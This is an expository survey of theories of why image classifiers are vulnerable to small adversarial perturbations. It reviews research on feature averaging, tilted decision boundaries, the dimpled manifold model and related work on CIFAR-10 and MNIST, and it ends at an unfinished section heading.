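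Li and colleagues prove that after a finite number of gradient descent steps from very small random weights, every hidden unit that pushes the output toward +1 has weights close to a multiple of the average of all the +1 centres. The weights of units that push the output toward −1 are likewise close to a multiple of the average of the −1 centres. They call this feature averaging. The network's clean accuracy is nearly perfect, but its accuracy under attack is close to zero when perturbations can be as long as order √(d/k).

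Li and colleagues also prove that if the network is trained to predict the cluster instead of just +1 or −1, each unit learns a single centre, and the classifier withstands perturbations of order √d. The more detailed labels don't guarantee this, because they describe another network that predicts every cluster correctly but is still fragile. The result therefore depends on which solution gradient descent finds.

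The theorems require strong assumptions. Li and colleagues assume that the number of coordinates grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, this suggests billions of coordinates, though they say weaker conditions may be enough. They found the same averaging in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 coordinates.

They looked for it in real pictures by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They retrained only the last two layers of a ResNet18, a standard image network, that had already been trained on CIFAR-10. With two labels, the weights for each group lined up about equally with the average representations of all five of its classes, while with ten labels, each set of weights lined up mainly with its own class. They then trained whole networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and those trained with ten labels were more accurate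 under PGD attacks on the two-group task.

Feature averaging therefore makes some networks fragile, but it can't easily account for how small the perturbations are. In the linear example, the attack's length is 1/√(2k) times the distance between two cluster centres, where k is the number of clusters. This ratio is 22% for ten clusters and falls to 2% only with 1,250. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks also learn from ten labels, yet they fail almost completely against perturbations within the 8/255 limit. Perhaps what a network learns for "cat" is an average over hundreds of kinds of cat picture, but the experiments with ten labels don't test that.

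### Class centres inside the network

The remaining version of the claim concerns a network's internal representations, and here the idea of a class centre has better support. Training often continues after a network classifies all its training pictures correctly. Vardan Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the representations in the last layer before the output then settle into a simple pattern, which they called neural collapse:

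- The representations of all the pictures in a class gather at their class mean.
- Measured from the overall average, the class means have equal lengths, and the angles between them are equal and as large as possible. With ten classes, each angle is about 96°.
- The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network gives the same answers as a nearest-centroid classifier applied to the representations.

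In the last layer, the boundary between two classes lies midway between their centres. The attacker, however, can change only the pixels, and a small change to them may move the input's representation a long way in that layer.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, examined where that movement ends. They trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 until the representations collapsed, then attacked the training pictures with ten steps of PGD at the 8/255 limit. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly affected the collapsed representations, but under attack, the representations of a class's pictures no longer gathered at a common point.

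The pattern partly returned when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked pictures by the label the network gave them. Each group's average representation pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean for that label, although its length varied from class to class. They call this "cluster leaping". They also ran targeted attacks to make the network give every picture of one class the label of the next. All of these attacks succeeded, and the group averages again lined up with the clean means of the target classes. Individual attacked pictures were still scattered around the other class's centre, more widely than clean ones.

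Part of this result follows from the design of the network, because the output weights line up with the class means and a high score for a class therefore requires a representation with a large component toward that class's mean. But an attack that only lowers the correct class's score could have left the representation between several classes, and Su and colleagues found that on average it did not. Their main results are for training pictures, since neural collapse doesn't hold on test pictures.

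Su and colleagues built a nearest-centroid classifier from each layer's representations, using the class means of the clean training pictures, and applied it to the adversarial examples. In the early layers, these classifiers still assigned about 40% of the examples to the correct class, for both training and test pictures, while the full network got almost all of the attacked training pictures wrong. The attack targeted the full network, so the 40% figure doesn't show how well an early-layer classifier would resist an attack aimed at it. But it suggests that many attacked pictures are near the centre of their own class in the early layers, and that the later layers move them to another class.

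## The tilted-boundary explanation: classifiers depart from the centroid boundary

The flat boundary midway between the centroids of two classes is, on average, as far from the classes as a flat boundary can be, but another flat boundary often separates them more accurately. Training therefore tilts the boundary away from the centroid position, and Tanay and Griffin argue that this tilt produces adversarial examples. Images occupy only a thin region of the space of possible inputs, and the boundary extends beyond that region. The boundary can separate the classes accurately within the region and still lie almost parallel to it, so that a small change is enough to move any image across the boundary.

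### Measuring the tilt

Tanay and Griffin compare each picture with its mirror image, the point at the same distance on the other side of the boundary, so they don't have to set a maximum attack length for adversarial examples. A linear classifier assigns the mirror image to the other class with the same confidence. If reflection turns class A exactly into class B, the classifier has no adversarial examples. Few real problems meet this condition, but the half-black and half-white pictures do, because reflection turns a black half white.

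To measure how far a classifier falls short, they reflect the centroid μ_A across the boundary and call the result m. An adversarial example is impressive if it is close to its starting point and far from the class that the classifier reports. They therefore define adversarial strength as

s = arctan(‖μ_B − m‖ / ‖μ_A − m‖).

Suppose that the centroids are D apart, the boundary passes through the midpoint between them, and the weight vector makes a deviation angle θ with the line joining them. The centroid μ_A then lies ½D cos θ from the boundary, so reflection moves it by D cos θ. The points μ_A, m and μ_B form a triangle with a right angle at m and a longest side of D, which makes the distance from m to μ_B equal to D sin θ. The strength is therefore

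s = arctan(D sin θ / D cos θ) = θ.

Adversarial strength is the deviation angle, which is zero for the nearest-centroid classifier and approaches 90° as the average attack size approaches zero. If the boundary does not pass through the midpoint between the class centroids, one class is more vulnerable than the other.

### A boundary that tilts without losing accuracy

In a simple example, each input has two coordinates, a and b. Coordinate a lies between 1 and 3 in class A and between −3 and −1 in class B, while b is always 0. The centroids are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). A classifier with weights (cos θ, sin θ) and a threshold of zero gives each input the score a cos θ + b sin θ. Since b is 0, the score has the same sign as a at any angle below 90°, and the classifier makes no mistakes.

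| Deviation angle | Accuracy | Distance from the boundary to the nearest points | Distance to the centroids | Distance to the farthest points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 60° | 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 80° | 100% | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 89° | 100% | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.052 |

At 89°, the shortest attack on the point (2, 0) ends at about (1.9994, −0.035). The attack hardly changes a, the only coordinate that distinguishes the classes, and gives b a value that no example of either class has.

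Once b varies, the tilted classifier stays perfect only while |b| tan θ is below 1, so |b| can reach 0.18 at 80° but only 0.017 at 89°. Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect of tilting for data that follow a bell curve in both directions. If the standard deviation along a is 1,000 times that along b, tilting the weights from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of the inputs, while the average attack becomes about six times shorter. By the same formula, tilting them to 89.9° would change about 17%.

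Tanay and Griffin show that, without strong outliers, a class centroid must lie more than one standard deviation from an accurate linear classifier's boundary, measured along the weight vector, or the classifier would misclassify too many members of that class. Tiny attacks on such a classifier therefore require a direction in which the data hardly vary.

### Why training tilts the boundary

Tanay and Griffin attribute strongly tilted boundaries to overfitting. Suppose the example has one extra training point, labelled A but located at (−2, 0.02), in the middle of class B. A line that puts this point on the same side as the rest of class A has to tilt by more than 88.8°, even if the threshold can move too. To fit this one point, the classifier puts nearly all its weight on a coordinate that is almost constant, and the average distance from the ordinary points to the boundary falls from 2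 to less than 0.04.

The same thing happened when Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white pictures with pure noise. No classifier can beat chance on noise, so the lowest possible error rate is 2.5%. With suitable regularization, an SVM had a training error of 2.2% and a deviation angle of about 3°. Without regularization, it fitted every training picture, including the noise, and its deviation angle was about 87°. The centroids are about 67 apart, so the average attack shrinks from an L2 norm of about 34 to about 1.6, which is a typical change of four brightness steps per pixel.

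This perturbation was barely visible and looked like static, as in the panda attack, even though the classifier was linear. Tanay and Griffin had objected that attacks on linear digit classifiers are too visible to reveal much about deep networks. Their noisy pictures show that a linear classifier can have inconspicuous adversarial examples too, if its boundary tilts far enough.

They trained SVMs to distinguish the digits 3 and 7 at seven levels of regularization. The deviation angle rose from about 4° at the strongest level to about 83° at the weakest, and the test error was lowest in between. They also sorted the directions perpendicular to the line between the centroids by how much the training digits vary along them. At moderate levels of regularization, the weights tilted mainly toward directions of high variance. At weak levels, they tilted more toward directions of low variance, but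 never toward those with no variance. This fits the overfitting account, because an SVM can't correct a training error using a direction along which all the training digits have the same value.

Up to a point, tilting the boundary away from the centroid boundary made the classifier more accurate on new digits, so gaining that accuracy meant losing some robustness. Beyond that point, the test error rose again while the attacks kept getting shorter. Tanay and Griffin regard only this excess tilt as a symptom of overfitting, and think that proper regularization can prevent it.

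### How the weight norm rescales the loss

L2 regularization adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the training loss, where λ sets its strength. It isn't obvious why this should affect the tilt, since multiplying the weights and the threshold by the same number leaves the boundary where it was. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explain the effect through the scale of the loss. Let t be a picture's distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the classifier gets the picture wrong. The score is this distance multiplied by ‖w‖, so the usual SVM loss for one picture is

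max(1 − ‖w‖t, 0).

If ‖w‖ is 100, the loss is zero for every picture more than 0.01 on the correct side. Only mistakes and near-mistakes matter, and training turns the boundary in whatever direction reduces them. If ‖w‖ is 0.01, the loss is 1 − 0.01t for every picture within a distance of 100, so all these pictures matter equally. Minimising the total loss then means maximising the average of t, which for classes of equal size requires a deviation angle of zero. Strong regularization keeps ‖w‖ small, which pulls the boundary toward the centroid position. The logistic regression loss behaves the same way at both extremes.

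Tanay and Griffin tested this on all 45 pairs of MNIST digits, using 3,000 training images per digit and 81 values of the regularization strength λ for each pair. With strong regularization, the boundaries ran parallel to those of the nearest-centroid classifier. As λ fell, they tilted toward directions of low variance, eventually fitting a few remaining training errors but leaving a very small average distance between the images and the boundary. How far they tilted depended on how hard the digits were to separate, and 7 against 9 is a much harder pair than 0 against 1. Too much regularization could also increase errors. The average distance doesn't depend on the threshold, so training barely constrained the threshold when λ was large, and the classifier for 1 against 8 had very high error rates at the largest λ.

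### Cross-entropy and features that do not vary

Overfitting needs some variation in the direction of the tilt, but *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019) describes a mechanism that works without any. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. When gradient descent minimises this loss for a linear classifier on separable data, it approaches the solution that has the smallest ‖w‖² + b² while giving every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The symbol b now denotes the threshold term added to the score. An SVM minimises ‖w‖² alone and gets the widest possible margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point.

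The extra b² matters if the data lie far from the origin. Take one training point per class, at (11, 1) and (9, 1). The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, with a margin of 1. It has weights (1, 0) and b = −10, so ‖w‖² + b² is 101. The weights (1, −5) with b = −5 give the two points the same scores of 1 and −1 but lower the sum to 51, so gradient descent tends toward this solution. Its margin is 0.196 and its deviation angle is about 79°. The second coordinate is 1 for both points and carries no information about the class, but its weight shifts both scores by −5, just as b does.

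In general, suppose that the training points have the constant value Δₖ along each of several perpendicular directions. Nar and colleagues prove that the margin is at most

1 / √(1/γ² + b² Σ Δₖ²),

where γ is the best possible margin. They infer that the margin is likely to get worse as the number of constant directions grows. That doesn't always follow, since b changes too. If the second coordinate in the example is 10 instead of 1, b shrinks to about −0.1 and the margin recovers to 0.71. Subtracting the average of the two points from both would remove the problem altogether.

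Nar and colleagues connect this to deep networks through the features in the last layer before the output, which are often low-rank, meaning they occupy only a few of the available dimensions. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on two CIFAR-10 classes. With one common training method, the 84 features in this layer occupied two dimensions. With two other methods, about 20 dimensions contained nearly all the variation.

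A poor margin in that layer doesn't translate directly into a poor margin in pixel space, as their attempted remedy showed. They proposed differential training, which applies the loss to differences between the features of examples from opposite classes, so that any constant part cancels. They prove that this finds the widest margin for a linear classifier. When they used the same loss on a network, it didn't produce a large margin in the input. The earlier layers could still turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the features.

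A second version, which uses a squared error on the differences between scores, worked much better. On planes against horses, it reached 94.65% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 93.65% for cross-entropy, and PGD needed much larger perturbations to fool it. But this version changed the shape of the loss as well as cancelling the constant features, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the improvement. It also involved only two classes and a small network. Nar and colleagues say that poor margins are not unique to cross-entropy. Neural collapse is also evidence against the tilted-boundary explanation, since in a collapsed network the last-layer boundary lies midway between the class centres.

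### Feature compression

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) compare the smallest successful attack on a network with the smallest one on the best possible classifier. They start with d training points in d dimensions, each with its own class and with coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. They assume the network is linear, with any number of layers, and outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others on each training point.

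Any two of these points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that chooses the nearest training point withstands any perturbation shorter than about half that distance, or about 39 when d = 3,072. Gao and colleagues prove that a perturbation of constant length, independent of d, is enough to fool the network. The perturbation they construct is typically about 2 long and reaches the boundary halfway along. The network's robustness is therefore smaller than the best possible by a factor of order √d.

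This happens because the weight vector for a class must give 0 on every other training point. It must therefore be perpendicular to d − 1 points, which leaves only one direction. With d = 3,072, a training point has a length of about √d, or 55, but its component along that direction is typically about 1. The network's score for the class depends only on this small component, which Gao and colleagues call feature compression. The result is an extreme tilt. Each class has a single training point, which is also its centroid, so the deviation angle is typically more than 88°.

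This result depends mostly on the requirement of exact outputs. Choosing the nearest of several fixed points is a linear rule, for the same reason that the nearest-centroid score is linear. A linear network could therefore be as robust as the best classifier if it only had to give the correct class the highest score. Gao and colleagues defend the requirement as a convenient assumption that agrees with the behaviour of trained networks. They also show, without this assumption, that an attack never needs to be longer than the part of the input that lies in the plane of the two classes' weight vectors, but this bound alone doesn't determine how long that part is.

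Their second problem has only two classes but 2ᵈ points. Each point is a sum of the same d random vectors, each with a plus or minus sign, and the sign of the last vector determines the class. The classes are again at least a constant times √d apart, yet an attack of constant length fools a linear network. The nearest-centroid classifier would get about 16% of the points wrong, because the other vectors interfere with the last one. A linear classifier that is always right has to use the one direction orthogonal to all the others. The tilt here therefore comes from the need for accuracy rather than from overfitting, and a nonlinear classifier could be accurate without it.

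Gao and colleagues use these results to argue against the linear explanation. Both the network and the best classifier tolerate random noise far better than a deliberate attack, so this gap can't explain why only the network is fragile. They attribute its fragility to the angle of the gradient rather than its size, which is close to Tanay and Griffin's explanation.

For nonlinear networks, they have a local result that holds only where the scores are nearly linear. It gives the same √d gap if the gradients and the difference between two classes point in independent random directions. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this condition assumes the large deviation angle that the theory is meant to explain. Gao and colleagues report that their predictions match experiments on trained networks, including ImageNet networks. This supports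 the claim that the gradients are badly aligned, but does not explain how training made them so.

### From flat boundaries to deep networks

The theory of tilt is exact for linear classifiers, but a deep network's boundary is curved and its gradient changes from image to image, so no single deviation angle describes it. Tanay and Griffin hypothesized in 2016 that adversarial examples in deep networks come from a nonlinear equivalent of excess tilt, because the faint noise that fools a badly overfitted SVM looks like the noise that fools GoogLeNet.

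In 2018 they tested one consequence of the tilted-boundary explanation on LeNet, a small convolutional network for digits. A network's score for an image is approximately the image's distance from the boundary times the length of the gradient, so a weight penalty should affect the network much as it affects an SVM. They trained one copy with a weight penalty of 0.0001 and another with 0.1. The heavily penalised copy had a lower test error, 1.2% against 1.6%. Its adversarial perturbations were larger and easier to interpret visually, although this comparison used only one example of each digit. Goodfellow and colleagues had found no benefit from a different weight penalty on their maxout networks.

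Tanay and Griffin report that weight decay, the form L2 regularization takes in gradient descent, seemed to help less against adversarial examples as their models became more nonlinear.

One of their earlier experiments suggests a reason. They rescaled every pixel of the digits to have the same variance before training a linear SVM. Its test error was only 1.2%, but its deviation angle was about 86°, larger than for any SVM trained on the original pixels. Rescaling had magnified pixels at the edge of the image that almost never change, and an attacker could alter the classification by changing those pixels without touching the digit. The SVM still had an L2 penalty, but it no longer measured distance in the original pixel space. Most of a deep network's weights also act on transformed features, so a penalty on them gives no guarantee about distances between images. Batch normalization performs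 a similar rescaling inside a network, which may partly explain why Galloway, Tanay and colleagues found networks more robust without it.

Overfitting also doesn't easily explain why perturbations transfer between networks. A boundary that tilts to fit the accidents of one training set should tilt differently for another, yet perturbations often fool networks trained on different images. Tilt that improves accuracy is consistent with transfer, because it depends on regularities that both training sets share.

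## The dimpled-manifold explanation: attacks leave the set of natural images

In June 2021, Shamir and colleagues proposed the dimpled manifold model, a deep-network counterpart of the tilted boundary, and revised it a year later. Like Tanay and Griffin, they think the boundary runs very close to the images and almost parallel to the region the images occupy. But in their model this region is the curved image manifold, and the boundary bends to follow it. They present the model as a replacement for the idea that attacks move images toward the centroid of another class.

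The dimpled-manifold illustration uses two classes, cats and guacamoles. All natural images lie on a horizontal sheet, the manifold, halfway up a glass cube, with clusters of cats and guacamoles scattered across it. In the centroid picture, the decision boundary is a vertical wall that winds between the clusters, and an attack moves a cat along the sheet toward the guacamoles. In the dimpled model, the boundary is another horizontal sheet that almost coincides with the first, with shallow dimples that dip just below each cluster of cats and rise just above each cluster of guacamoles. A cat's shortest path across this boundary is straight down, off the manifold, which brings it no closer to any guacamole.

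### Clinging, then dimpling

Shamir and colleagues describe how training could produce such a boundary:

1. A network starts with random weights, so its boundary has a random orientation. In some regions it passes well above the images and in others well below them.
2. Where the boundary passes above the images, the network puts every image in the region in the same class. Training pushes the boundary down at the clusters this gets wrong and does nothing at the others. Where the boundary passes below the images, training pushes it up. In both cases it moves toward the manifold. This is the clinging phase, which typically takes only a few epochs, or passes through the training set.
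3. Training then shapes the boundary locally so that it passes on the correct side of each cluster. This is the dimpling phase, which is usually slower.

"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" compares how training shapes the decision boundary to bending a sheet of metal with many tiny hammer blows. A gentle bend can cover several training images and the space between them, which might explain why the network also classifies new images correctly.

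The first version of the paper gave another reason to expect dimples. A wall that winds between many clusters has to pass each one on a particular side, and each choice can make the next cluster harder to get around. Dimples don't conflict in this way, because a sheet can pass below one cluster and above another if the two are apart.

### Why the gradients would be steep

In the dimpled-manifold model, the score also changes steeply in directions perpendicular to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues argue that this makes training easier, because a steeper slope allows shallower dimples.

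A simple formula shows how this works. Let u be the position along the manifold, z the height above it, and h(u) the height of the boundary. Suppose that the score for "cat" over "guacamole" rises with height at a constant rate s:

g(u, z) = s(z − h(u)).

A natural image has z = 0, so its score is −s·h(u). If a cat image has a score of 5, the boundary passes 5/s below it. With s = 50, a downward attack needs to be only 0.1 long. Suppose the nearest guacamole image is 10 away and has a score of −5. Along the manifold, the score falls by an average of 1 per unit of distance, so an attack that stays on the manifold has to be about 5 long, fifty times as long as the downward attack.

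The formula also shows a gap in the argument. Training uses only images with z = 0, so if s doubles and every dimple becomes half as deep, the training scores and the loss stay the same. Shallower dimples therefore give the network no advantage in this example. If training does tend to produce steep slopes, the reason must be how gradient descent changes the weights. The first version of the paper suggested that steep slopes are possible because networks add up a huge number of inputs, which is also the mechanism in the linear explanation.

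### Simulations and distances to the boundary

Shamir and colleagues observed the two phases in small simulations. They placed training points of two classes on a line in a square, and then on a flat sheet in a cube. They trained a network with 4,000 hidden ReLU units for 200 epochs on each data set. Both times, the decision boundary moved very close to the data in the first few epochs and then formed gentle dimples around the points. The input gradients at the training points were nearly perpendicular to the line or sheet.

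These simulations show that clinging and dimpling can happen, but they have only one off-manifold direction, while real images have thousands. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues used an autoencoder with 128 dimensions, which leaves 2,944 directions perpendicular to the manifold. If the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, it is steep in only one of these directions, and the picture of the cube doesn't show which one.

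They could not view a boundary in 3,072 dimensions directly, so they measured its average distance from CIFAR-10 images after each epoch. In the first version, they merged the ten classes into two, even-numbered and odd-numbered labels, and followed the adversarial direction from 100 random images until the classification changed. The revised version used ResNet50, a larger standard network, with all ten classes and images from the test set. Both times the distance fell during the first epochs and then stopped falling, as the dimpled-manifold model predicts.

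This is weak evidence for the model, because an average distance doesn't show direction. A boundary that tilted early in training could produce the same curve. Shamir and colleagues also found that the distance was already small before training, which they attribute to the high number of dimensions. Clinging can therefore explain only part of the closeness.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined the decision boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images in more detail. For each image they looked for the shortest perturbation that changed its class, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, and for an ordinarily trained network even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see. The boundary was usually close in random directions between these 50 as well,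 although the figures leave out directions in which it lay outside the range of valid pixel values.

An image's class has boundaries with nine other classes. If all nine were flat, this search would find at most nine directions, because every remaining direction would be parallel to all the boundaries. The boundaries must therefore bend, as they do in the dimpled model but not in the linear theory of tilt, although a bent boundary doesn't have to follow the image manifold.

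### What the model would explain

Shamir and colleagues apply the model to several puzzles:

- **A guacamole next to every cat.** The space below the manifold is full of inputs that the network classifies as guacamole, although they don't look like it. An adversarial example is one of these pseudo-images.
- **Tiny perturbations.** If the score changes steeply off the manifold, a short step is enough to change the class.
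- **Perturbations of similar length.** The boundary runs roughly parallel to a cluster of cats, so it is about equally far from all of them.
- **A noisy appearance.** A typical unit vector perpendicular to the direction of the nearest guacamole spreads its length over all the coordinates. Each gets about 1/√n, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10, and the result looks like static.
- **A trade-off between accuracy and robustness.** Limiting the slope in every direction forces the boundary to bend more sharply around the training images, which makes the network harder to train.

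The explanation of why perturbations look like noise is the least convincing, because it describes a random perpendicular direction and an attack doesn't choose its direction at random. In an appendix, Shamir and colleagues show that the appearance also depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. Perturbations with a limited L2 norm tend to form a halo along the object's outline. An L-infinity attack such as FGSM enlarges the faint changes in the background until they are as big as those on the object, so the whole perturbation looks like static.

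The 2022 revision focused the model more on training. The 2021 version made three testable claims: natural images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, the boundary passes very close to it, and the gradient is large and roughly perpendicular to it. Shamir and colleagues considered the first common knowledge. They said the second was equivalent to the known fact that almost every image has an adversarial example nearby, so it couldn't distinguish their model from others. The revision replaced these two claims with the claim that training has a clinging phase and a dimpling phase, kept the claim about gradients, and added the simulations in two and three dimensions.

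The revision removes the similar length of perturbations from its list of puzzles. It also drops a section suggesting that people resist adversarial examples because their visual system projects what they see back onto the manifold of natural images.

### Weights that training leaves alone

Steep off-manifold gradients can arise even if training has no preference for them, as Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove for a simple network. It has d inputs and m hidden units, and its output is

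N(x) = u₁ max(w₁ · x, 0) + … + uₘ max(wₘ · x, 0).

The sign of the output determines the class. Each output weight uᵢ is set at random to 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed. Training changes only the weight vectors wᵢ, whose entries start as Gaussian random numbers with variance 1/d. The training set can be any size, but all its points must lie in a linear subspace P with ℓ fewer dimensions than the input space.

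Gradient descent changes each wᵢ by adding multiples of training inputs. All of these inputs lie in P, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P never changes. The network therefore keeps its random initial response to anything outside P.

Melamed and colleagues derive two results from this. The first concerns the input gradient at any point of P where k of the hidden units are active. With a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the gradient perpendicular to P has a length of at least

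√(kℓ / 2md).

If half the units are active and P has few dimensions compared with d, this is about 0.5.

A steep gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the slope may change along the way. The second result shows that one exists if ℓ is at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With high probability, a perturbation perpendicular to P then changes the class of x, and its length is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

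where k′ is the number of active units that push against the current answer. The same direction works for many inputs, pointing one way for one class and the opposite way for the other, much like "up" and "down" in the cube.

The second result has little bearing on networks of realistic size. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions contain 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. If these directions made up P, ℓ would be 2,856, and the condition would allow at most eight hidden units. Suppose the network's output is 5 and a quarter of the units push against it. The perturbation could then have a length of up to 235, while an input with coordinates of size 1 has a length of only 55. The bound becomes useful only in much higher dimensions.

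The proof also suggests two remedies, since the vulnerability comes from initial weights that training doesn't remove. One is to start with smaller weights, and the other is to use L2 regularization, which shrinks the part of each weight vector perpendicular to P that the training data don't restore. Melamed and colleagues show that both can make the network more robust to perturbations perpendicular to the data, and their experiments suggest that the effect may extend to deeper networks.

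Leftover initial weights are probably only part of the explanation. Shamir and colleagues used weight decay in their small simulations, and the boundary still stayed close to the data. Their line and sheet also lay at a height of 0.5 instead of passing through the origin, so training did change the weights on the constant coordinate. In a synthetic experiment in the first version of their paper, where the data lay in a linear subspace and a linear boundary could separate the classes, attacks stayed almost entirely within the subspace. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers how steep the gradient is off the subspace but not whether it is steeper along it.

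### Attacks that stay on the manifold

If adversarial examples depend on leaving the manifold, an attack that has to stay on it should mostly fail. This is hard to test with photographs because nobody knows exactly where their manifold is. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, therefore generated their own images, called Squiggles. Each is a 60-by-60-pixel greyscale picture of a curve, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. In the SineNet version, 1,200 numbers determine the curve as a sum of sine waves, while the simpler Taylor version uses 14 coefficients. Changing these numbers always gives another Squiggle, and a program can compute its correct label.

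Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, another standard image network, on 66 million SineNet pictures without repeating any. It classified 98.75% of new pictures correctly. A PGD attack on the pixels, with an L2 norm of 0.15, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%, although the changes were very hard to see. They then ran PGD on the 1,200 numbers instead and recomputed the correct label after each attack. Across nine attack sizes, the lowest accuracy was 94.8%. Larger attacks often changed the correct label too, and could make the picture easier to classify. Restricting attacks to the manifold removed more than 90% of the adversarial errors.

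The remaining errors were also more understandable. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far the 1,200 numbers had to change before the correct label changed. Pictures on which the on-manifold attack succeeded needed a smaller change than average and often looked ambiguous. The pixel attack worked on nearly any picture, including ones with an obvious crossing.

They next trained the network on pictures with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to each pixel, which in effect thickens the manifold. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This seems to conflict with the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, where training with noise barely helped. The difference may be due to how large the noise was relative to the attack. Along any single direction, the noise in the Squiggles is typically about 0.08, or about half the length of the attack. The noise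 in the digit experiments moved the images only about 0.25 along the direction of an attack of length 7.

The Squiggles experiment is good evidence that attacks can depend on leaving the manifold, but it doesn't show that the boundary clings to the manifold or forms dimples, because a tilted boundary would also be much closer to the images in directions in which the data don't vary. Squiggles also differs from photographs, which don't come with exact labels or in unlimited numbers. With only about 33,000 training pictures, accuracy on clean Squiggles fell to 89.35%. Salvatore and colleagues object that leaving the manifold can't be the full explanation, because David Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples in 2019.

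### How much of image space one class fills

Salvatore and colleagues look at all the inputs that a network assigns to a class, and not only those near photographs. They define the network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as every input to which it gives a "cat" probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the probability is high enough. They then measure how the samples vary with the participation ratio,

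(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of input dimensions and the λs are the variances along the samples' principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is along one direction and D if it is equal in all directions.

Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the set of images an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class has about 3,060 dimensions, while the photographs in that class have about 10. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 dimensions for the network's set and about 20 for the photographs. They conclude that there are exponentially many images that a network confidently calls cats and a person would not. They think this causes adversarial examples, because a set that fills almost the whole space is close to every image.

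They support this with a calculation that simplifies the perceptual manifold to an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, its expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still longer than any CIFAR-10 perturbation within the usual limit, since those have a length of at most 1.7.

The comparison between 3,060 and 20 is also uneven, because the network's figure covers every image it accepts as a cat, while the figure for people covers only photographs of cats. People still recognise a cat under a little random noise, so the set of images they accept as cats extends in all 3,072 dimensions too. Even the figure for photographs depends on the method used. For example, capturing 95% of the variance of the whole data set takes 216 dimensions.

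The network's estimated dimension depends heavily on the starting images. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072 before the search begins. Salvatore and colleagues found that for the networks with the highest estimates, the search barely moved the noise, so the estimate mostly reflects the noise. If they had started from single-colour images, which vary in only three dimensions, and moved them just as little, the ratio would have been near 3. They also tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and got about the same dimension for gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

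A high dimension doesn't imply a large volume either. A set of thin threads and specks could vary in every direction and come close to every image while having almost no volume. The claim about exponentially many images is about volume, so the dimension estimates alone can't establish it.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the more robust ones had lower dimensions, down to a participation ratio of about 250. They read this as confirmation that high dimension causes fragility. The lower dimensions may partly result from the method, because noise must be changed more before a robust network confidently classifies it as a cat, and larger changes remove more of the noise's variation.

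One of their control experiments measured how far images had to move before various networks confidently classified them as trucks, starting from either random noise or photographs of other things. The distance was consistently shorter from photographs, but only slightly. If the boundary stayed close to the manifold of natural images in particular, as the dimpled model proposes, we would expect photographs to be much closer to it than noise. The result suggests that boundaries are close to inputs of every kind, though it isn't decisive, because the experiment measured the distance to a confident "truck" classification and not to the nearest boundary.

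## The feature-scaling explanation: attacks change features that differ over small distances

In the dimpled manifold model, the score is steep in directions in which natural images don't vary, so those directions carry no information about the class. In the feature-scaling explanation, images do vary in the sensitive directions, though very slightly, and this variation helps to predict the class. A classifier has to amplify the variation to use it, which also makes the classifier sensitive to an attacker's small changes.

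Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine-learning papers, offered a version of this idea in reply to the dimpled manifold model of Shamir and colleagues. In a YouTube video about their paper, dated 27 June 2021, he spends about six minutes on what he calls the "stretchy feature model". He says in the video's description that he disagrees with the paper and is "not an authority". His model is informal commentary, not a peer-reviewed result. The mathematics below is textbook statistics and does not come from him.

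*Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), a peer-reviewed paper, presented a related idea two years before his. It argued that classifiers are vulnerable because they are sensitive to patterns that really do predict the class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour ears and tails over an equally predictive pattern that people can't see. In an interview for the Super Data Science Podcast's *OpenAssistant* (2023), Kilcher explained this argument with an airplane and a fox. An attacker adds only the finest detail of a fox's fur to the airplane, the differences between neighbouring pixels. A person still sees an airplane, but the network detects a texture that belonged to foxes in its training data.

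### The best weights for features of different scales

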